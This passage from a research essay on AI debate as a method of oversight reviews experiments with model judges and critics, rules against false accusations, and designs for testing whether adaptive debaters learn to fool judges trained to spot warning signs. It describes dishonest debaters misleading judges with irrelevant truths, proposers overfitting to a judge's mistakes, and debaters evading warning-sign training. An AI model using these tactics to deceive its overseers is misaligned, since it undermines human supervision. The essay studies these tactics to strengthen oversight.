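Full debate scored higher than consultancy in seven of the eight rows, but two of those leads, for gpt-oss on programming and the smaller Qwen pair on mathematics, were small enough to be chance. A judge who reads only the answer is harder to beat, because on mathematics the proposer's speeches made judges worse. Full debate was clearly ahead of that judge in only four rows, and it was behind in the last row. With simpler instructions for the judge, the larger Qwen pair's gain over consultancy on programming fell from 14 points to about 7.

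Elasky and colleagues explain the programming and puzzle results by two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. In the two pairings that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge to begin with.

Those two judges also checked less often when a critic was present. In the transcripts the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts included its own working 67% to 82% of the time without a critic and 16% to 31% with one. For Qwen3-4B, the rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. The three judges that benefited from debate did their own working in at least 91% of correct verdicts when a critic was present. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairings, the experiment can't show which matters more, or whether both simply reflect more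 capable models.

The update makes the successful judges look less impressive. It compares how often judges were right when the critic was right and when the critic was wrong. For the larger Qwen pair, whose judge nearly always showed its own working, the rate was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when it was wrong. The problems that fool a critic are probably harder, which accounts for some of the drop. Still, Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was mostly "rubber stamping", although it had been told to verify the solution itself. A judge can write out a calculation and still adopt the critic's conclusion.

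This would be dangerous with a dishonest critic, but the experiment didn't include one. The critics were free to agree, had no reward to pursue, and let wrong answers through more often than they invented objections to right ones. In the three pairings that benefited, debate reduced wrong acceptances by 7 to 10 points without increasing wrong rejections much. The researchers agreed with a reader that their debates were not adversarial. The results show that an honest second opinion helps a judge who is worse at the task, which is a much easier case than facing a debater trained to win.

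### When a few checks make things worse

Another 2026 experiment appears to show the opposite, because judges did worse when they could check facts. A researcher had an AI model invent three continents, each with a page of politics and history, and write 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each question over three rounds, one arguing for the true answer and the other for a false one. The judge couldn't read the page, but could pick statements from the debate and ask a third copy of Llama, which had read it, whether the text supported them.

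The table shows how often the dishonest debater won, with 318 debates behind each figure.

| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

For the larger judge, one check more than quadrupled the number of mistakes. The smaller judge's results are less clear, since chance could easily explain the difference between 18.6% and 21.4%. With 20 checks, the larger judge made no mistakes, but this was over only 39 debates. If its true mistake rate were still 5.3%, that would happen about one time in eight.

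The researcher read the debates that judges got right without checks and wrong with them, and found two main causes of the errors. One was that the fact-checker wrongly rejected something true, or nearly true, that the honest debater had said. This happened in about 60% of the larger judge's cases. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a fine "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't mention whether anyone had disputed it. The checker should have answered that the text did not address the point, but it answered no, which made the honest debater look like a liar.

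This first cause is largely a design fault that a better fact-checker would reduce. But anyone who gives a good judge an unreliable tool risks the same problem. A judge who is wrong in 2% of debates will make more mistakes if she defers to a check that is wrong 5% of the time.

The second cause accounted for about 80% of the smaller judge's cases and is likely to be more general. The judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, confirmed it, and concluded that this debater had the better case. The councillor would make the same mistake if she confirmed that the footbridge had passed its May inspection and felt reassured about the rods.

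A check should change her mind only as far as its result depends on the answer to the question. If $S$ means that the bridge is safe, a confirmed statement multiplies the odds of safety by

$$\frac{P(\text{confirmed} \mid S)}{P(\text{confirmed} \mid \text{not } S)}$$

The deck would have passed in May whether or not a rod has since cracked, so this ratio is about 1 and the check doesn't help the judge. A record that engineers examined the rods last week and found no crack would be far more likely if the bridge were safe. When a judge can check only one or two statements, the value of those checks depends mostly on choosing the right statements, and a weak judge is bad at choosing.

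The two experiments are compatible. Elasky and colleagues' judges could see the whole problem and had a critic who usually pointed to the right place. The judges in the fictional worlds could not see the evidence and had to decide what to ask. Letting the honest debater choose what the judge checks might combine the advantages of both, since the honest debater knows which fact would expose its opponent. But the dishonest debater would need the same right, and would use it to have the judge confirm harmless truths.

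It is hard to say how far the warning about limited checks generalises. The models were small and well behind current ones, the debaters weren't trained against the judge, and the larger judge was already right 98% of the time without any checks, so checks could raise its accuracy only slightly but could lower it a lot. On harder questions, where an unaided judge does badly, even a flawed check might help. People misread fact-checks and trust those who say true but irrelevant things, so limited checks could probably mislead human judges too.

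### Rules against false accusations

Checking also matters when one debater accuses the other of manipulation. Debate rules can make a false accusation riskier or easier to expose. Most of the evidence about such rules comes from experiments that used them for another purpose and didn't compare debates with and without them.

The simplest rule is that an accuser must quote the exact words it objects to, and software confirms that the opponent wrote them. This would stop accusers from inventing quotations or complaining vaguely about an opponent's whole manner. Anthropic's experiment with Claude 2 used software to verify quotations from a passage, but its reported results don't show how much the verification contributed.

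A quotation rule doesn't stop a debater from quoting "fracture-critical" accurately and calling it a smokescreen. It might even make that accusation more persuasive, because a judge who sees a confirmed quotation may treat the charge as confirmed too, just as judges in the fictional worlds gave debaters credit for irrelevant truths. The rule also hurts honest critics, whose best complaint may be about something their opponent left out, which they can't quote from the opponent's argument. A sensible version would let the critic quote the missing fact from a source, such as the line in the inspection report that limits the inspection to the deck.

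Developers could also penalise accusations that the judge finds to be spurious. Suppose an accuser gains $G$ when the judge believes it and loses $P$ when she rules the charge spurious. Let $b_T$ and $b_F$ be her chances of believing a true and a false accusation, and $s_T$ and $s_F$ her chances of ruling each one spurious. The penalty deters false accusations without deterring true ones if

$$\frac{b_F}{s_F}\,G < P < \frac{b_T}{s_T}\,G$$

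This is Spence's condition again, with the judge's rulings making the expected penalty higher for false accusations than for true ones. If she believes 60% of true accusations and rules 10% of them spurious, but believes 30% of false ones and rules 40% of them spurious, any penalty between 0.75 and 6 times $G$ will deter false accusations without deterring true ones. If she believes 30% and rules 40% spurious for true and false accusations alike, both limits are 0.75 times $G$ and no penalty can deter only the false ones. The rule therefore works best for accusations that a judge can check, like those about invented quotations, and worst for accusations about motives.

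A large penalty also discourages honest critics from speaking when they are unsure. With the first set of numbers and a penalty of 3, a critic that is 70% confident it has found a real error expects to lose slightly by mentioning it. With a penalty of 1, it expects to gain, while a debater that knows its accusation is false still expects to lose. Barnes and colleagues' human debaters could lose a whole debate for a misleading move, but that was one rule among many and nobody measured its effect. Elasky and colleagues plan to train debaters under rules that give a critic nothing for agreeing with a correct answer and a negative reward for losing an argument about it. A critic would then at least earn a higher reward for staying silent than for a failed accusation, which wasn't the case for Brown-Cohen and Kenton's critic.

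A right of reply has more direct support, since it partly corrected the verdicts of Brown-Cohen and Kenton's weakened judge. Elasky and colleagues found that, among the pairings that benefited from a critic, removing every speech after the first critique left the verdict unchanged in 94% to 99% of debates. Their critics rarely made false objections, though, so replies had little to correct, and the result isn't evidence that replies are useless against a lying critic. A right of reply can also hurt an honest critic, because it gives a dishonest proposer a chance to explain away a real error, possibly with the last word.

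If both debaters write their final statements at the same time, without seeing each other's, neither can wait for its opponent to finish and then attack, as the critic in the MATH experiment learned to do. Either debater could still make a new accusation that the other can't answer, so the judge would also have to disregard anything new in the final statements. An honest critic then loses the chance to point out a lie that first appears in its opponent's final statement, but the judge should be disregarding that lie as well.

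The debaters in Elasky and colleagues' experiment wrote their speeches simultaneously in every round, but the researchers didn't compare this with taking turns. Their judge always read the critic's speech second. Writing simultaneously can't remove an advantage that comes from reading order, and that advantage was large in Liu and colleagues' detective debates. Experimenters would therefore need to vary the order or show each debate to two judges in opposite orders.

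Word limits prevent a debater from overwhelming its opponent with accusations. Brown-Cohen and Kenton needed them to stop their critic from winning almost every debate, but they had no honest critic with a complicated error to explain, and such a critic would suffer most from a limit. An equal limit for both sides also favours the accuser whenever a six-word charge takes forty words to answer. A fairer rule might deduct the length of the reply from the accuser's allowance unless the judge upholds the charge of manipulation. This would discourage false accusations without penalising true ones, provided the judge can tell them apart.

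## How can a judge be tested against debaters who adapt?

No published experiment appears to have taught judges a list of warning signs and then let debaters adapt to those judges. Psychologists have taught people the signs of lying, but did not let the liars learn from the verdicts. AI researchers have trained debaters against judges who had not been taught any signs.

The nearest design is in *Beyond Risk Cues* (2026), where an AI judge reads a debate about a video and then decides whether the video is a scam. To train a debater, the researchers collected candidate debates about each video and kept those most likely to lead another model to the wrong label. They then trained the judge on labelled examples that included this debater's misleading arguments, instead of giving it a list of warning signs. They did not train the debater against the trained judge.

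In that experiment, the researchers split the training videos in half and trained a debater on each half. In the judge's practice debates, each debater argued only about videos from the half it had not trained on. This precaution is worth copying because a debater may argue differently about videos it has trained on, and a judge could learn patterns that disappear when the videos are new.

The essay *Can we trust the judge* comes closer in its aims. It proposes an experiment that nobody has run, in which one debater would train on data from psychology experiments to exploit human biases. Another model would block claims that seemed likely to do this, or warn the judge about them, and researchers would measure how well people told true claims from manipulative ones. But the debater would not learn from the judge's verdicts, so it could not discover which claims escape the warnings.

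### A design with eight groups

An experiment to answer this question would compare judges taught the warning signs with untaught judges, adaptive debaters with fixed ones, and debates that allow accusations with debates that bar them. Testing every combination would take eight groups.

The untaught judges should take a course of the same length on something irrelevant, because people can improve with practice alone, as the *Tetris* players did. The fixed debaters should use arguments written before the course existed. The adaptive debaters should train with the kind of judge and the rule on accusations that they will face in the test, so the researchers need four separately trained pairs. Both debaters in each pair should train, since the aim is to learn whether the winning strategy is honest.

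The rule against accusations should cover only those about an opponent's style or motives. The honest debater in the footbridge example must still be able to say that the inspectors never looked at the rods. A ban on all criticism would remove most of what makes debate useful, and the experiment would measure the effect of that loss.

Some honest arguments must also show the warning signs. The researchers could choose half of the questions so that a full, true answer needs technical terms or a long explanation. Without such questions, a judge who condemned every use of jargon would seem accurate, and a dishonest debater would have no warning signs to point to when accusing an honest opponent.

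Recent experiments with human judges suggest other precautions. Carro and colleagues asked judges for their answer and their confidence before and after the debate, and arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. Each person judged only one debate, so nothing carried over from earlier ones. The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) began with no strong opinion, so that experiment could not show how debate affects people who already have one. The paper concluded from the judges' errors that better training might make them more accurate, which is a reason to run the test.

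Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict so that the question would not prompt judges to look for it. This timing matters most for the untaught groups, because an early question about manipulation would partly teach them to watch for it.

### What to measure

The main outcome is accuracy, but the four combinations of judge and debater have to be read together. Suppose the results looked like this (the numbers are invented):

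| | Fixed debaters | Adaptive debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Untaught judges | 60% | 55% |
| Taught judges | 70% | 50% |

Teaching adds 10 points against fixed debaters and subtracts 5 against adaptive ones, a difference of 15 points. Untaught judges also lose 5 points when debaters adapt, because practice makes debaters more persuasive to anyone. Researchers who tested only taught judges would see a fall of 20 points and might attribute all of it to evasion.

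Taught judges could be tested against two groups of debaters, one trained against untaught judges and the other against taught ones, to see whether the second group had learned to get around the course. If the judges were right 65% of the time against the first group but only 50% against the second, the second group would have learned something specific to the lessons.

After the verdict, each judge should also say whether each debater argued dishonestly. Those answers provide the hit rate and false-alarm rate needed to calculate discrimination ($d'$) and suspicion bias ($c$). Suspicion that falls equally on both debaters would not show up in the verdict alone.

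To measure how often accusations stick, researchers can show some judges a debate with an accusation and others the same debate without the accusation or the reply to it. If a share $H$ of judges find the honest debater manipulative without the accusation and $H'$ find it manipulative with it, the accusation sticks to a share

$$a = \frac{H' - H}{1 - H}$$

of those who would otherwise have trusted the honest debater. The same calculation for dishonest debaters gives $b$, and comparing the two shows whether accusations help the judge or mislead her.

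### How many verdicts the test needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a fall in accuracy from $p_1$ to $p_2$. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

verdicts. For a fall from 70% to 60%, this is $7.84 \times 0.45 / 0.01$, or about 350 per group.

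The 15-point difference in the table depends on four uncertain percentages instead of two. Detecting it takes about 330 verdicts in each of the four groups, and detecting a 10-point difference would take about 740. With 350 verdicts in each of all eight groups, the researchers could combine the debates with and without accusations and detect a difference of about 10 points. But they could reliably tell whether allowing accusations made the problem worse only if it changed that difference by at least about 21 points.

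Eight groups of 350 make 2,800 verdicts. Liu and colleagues paid each judge at most $5 for about 15 minutes and excluded 31 of 400 people. At those rates, researchers would need to recruit about 3,000 people and pay them about $15,000, plus pay for their time on the course.

These calculations assume that the verdicts are independent. If each judge gives ten verdicts, and verdicts by the same judge have a correlation of 0.1, the researchers need 1.9 times as many verdicts, or about 670 per group. Using many judges on a few questions causes a similar problem. Liu and colleagues' 369 verdicts were all about four detective stories, so adding judges would not have shown whether the results held for other stories.

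A single training run is an even narrower sample. One run might produce a debater that gets around the course while another run with the same settings doesn't. Adding more judges doesn't solve this, because they would all be judging the product of one run. The researchers should therefore train each debater several times from different random starting points.

A judge might also make no mistakes in the test. If her true failure rate is $f$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent debates is $(1-f)^n$. This falls to 5% when $f$ is about $3/n$, so if she has no failures in 300 debates, we can be 95% confident that she fails in less than 1% of debates. For the 39 debates without a failure in the fictional-worlds experiment, the upper bound is nearly 8%.

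The bound holds only for the kind of debater and question in the test. A judge could decide 300 debates correctly against a liar who uses jargon, then be fooled in most debates by one who leaves out an awkward fact. More debates with the first liar would tighten the bound but wouldn't show how well she does against the second.

### Practised human debaters

People can read the course, think about what it leaves out and write a lie that exploits the gap, without first trying thousands of arguments. They can also try ideas that a language model would almost never produce on its own.

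But people learn slowly. If a debate takes an hour, as it did for Barnes and colleagues' judges, forty practice debates take a working week. People also can't compare thousands of versions of an argument or invent consistent details as quickly as an AI system, so a judge who does well against practised humans may still fail against a trained model. The choice of debater has changed results before. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* found debate effective with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4.

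### Choosing the best of N arguments

An easier method, called best-of-N, is to have a model write N arguments, use an AI judge to score how convincing each one is, and keep the one with the highest score. The debater doesn't need to be retrained, and increasing N makes it adapt more to the judge.

In 2026, Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N to imitate debate training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, acted as the judge and estimated how likely each solution was to be correct. The critic favoured critiques that lowered the judge's estimate, and the proposer favoured solutions that survived them.

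The researchers could vary the pressure on each side without generating new text. If the 50 solutions are ranked from worst to best by the judge's estimate, the chance that the best of $n$ random draws is the one with rank $r$ is

$$\left(\frac{r}{50}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{50}\right)^n$$

With one draw, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being selected. The chance rises to 18% with ten draws and 33% with twenty.

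The experiment used only 28 questions, covering programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet got right in some attempts but in no more than 60% of them. When the proposer adapted to the judge without a critic, its accuracy on the puzzles rose by about 20 points. On the programming problems, the judge approved more of its solutions while fewer of them were correct. The proposer had overfitted to the judge, meaning it had adapted to the judge's mistakes.

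Adding a critic reduced this problem on programming and proofs, where the judge approved fewer solutions and more of the selected ones were correct. Letting the proposer reply raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. Choosing the most damaging critique instead of a typical one made almost no difference on average, but the estimates were too noisy to rule out a small effect.

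In their early reinforcement learning runs, Brown-Cohen and Kenton instead found that debate with a critic that did not train worked no better than having no critic, so they concluded that the critic had to train alongside the solver. The two experiments used different models and tasks, but Arcadia Alignment also suggests that its own proposer may not have adapted enough for a stronger critic to matter. A test of taught judges could likewise be falsely reassuring if the debaters don't adapt enough.

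Researchers should check a critique's accusations as well as the judge's verdict, because a false accusation can lead a judge to the right verdict. In one case, a program used a wrong formula for the average number of steps that a random walk takes to visit every point in a network. For three points in a row, starting in the middle, the formula gives 6, but the correct average is 5. When one critique failed to find a mistake, the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. When another said that the right number was 4, the judge's estimate fell to zero.

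The right number is 5, because the first step reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes four more steps on average. The critic was right that the program was wrong, but the critic's proof was wrong too. Researchers who looked only at the verdict would count this as a true accusation. To measure how often judges accept false accusations, researchers have to check each accusation separately from the answer it attacks.

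Best-of-N can miss strategies that the model rarely uses. If a way around the course appears in 6% of the model's arguments, the chance that it won't appear in 50 samples is about 5%. If it appears in 0.1%, that chance is 95%. The method also starts over on each question, so the debater can't learn a trick on one question and use it on the next.

Best-of-N can also exaggerate adaptation. A commenter on *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* points out that it is a little like giving the debater a perfect model of the judge. A debater in a real debate can't try out 50 arguments on the judge and submit the winner.

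### Reinforcement learning

If a rare trick wins debates, reinforcement learning can make it common and carry it from one question to another. *Research update* warns that sampling methods can miss behaviour that the original model would almost never produce.

But reinforcement learning needs far more verdicts than people can give. Each training step in that experiment used 512 debates, so a run of 100 steps needs 51,200. Human judges would need 12,800 hours to judge them at 15 minutes per debate. An AI judge therefore has to replace them during training, and the debater may learn to exploit weaknesses in the AI judge that people don't share. The researchers would have to teach the AI judge the same signs, check that it makes roughly the same mistakes as people who have learned them, and use human judges for the final test.

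The cost is manageable for small models if the judge is an AI. *Research update* estimates about $250 for a run of 100 steps with a 30-billion-parameter model. Training the four pairs of debaters three times each would cost about $3,000, or perhaps ten times as much with a larger or newer model. By comparison, Arcadia Alignment's method cost about $500 per question, mostly because of the replies. Without the replies, the method would need about a twentieth as many calls to the debating model.

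Training can also fail to find a good strategy, as it did with Guan and Hou's small models. A steady win rate doesn't show that the debaters have finished adapting, because both sides may be improving at the same pace. Brown-Cohen and Kenton checked for this by matching each version of one player against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. The solver improved consistently only for about the first 40% of training, and the critic only for about the first 25%.

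Before the main test, researchers could also check that the debater's training is strong enough for it to find a known weakness. They could give an AI judge a deliberate blind spot, such as trusting any argument under fifty words, and see whether the debater finds it. If it doesn't, its failure to beat a taught judge is only weak evidence that the course works.

Before they blame the course for a poor result, researchers should confirm that the critic recognises correct answers better than the judge does, the condition Elasky and colleagues identified. They should also use the same word limits in every group, so that length doesn't skew the comparison.

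A sensible order would be to try best-of-N on a few questions, then train debaters with reinforcement learning, and finally give their transcripts and the course to practised human debaters. If the humans can still write a lie that fools the judge, the trained debaters have missed a strategy, and the judge's record against them overstates how hard she is to fool.
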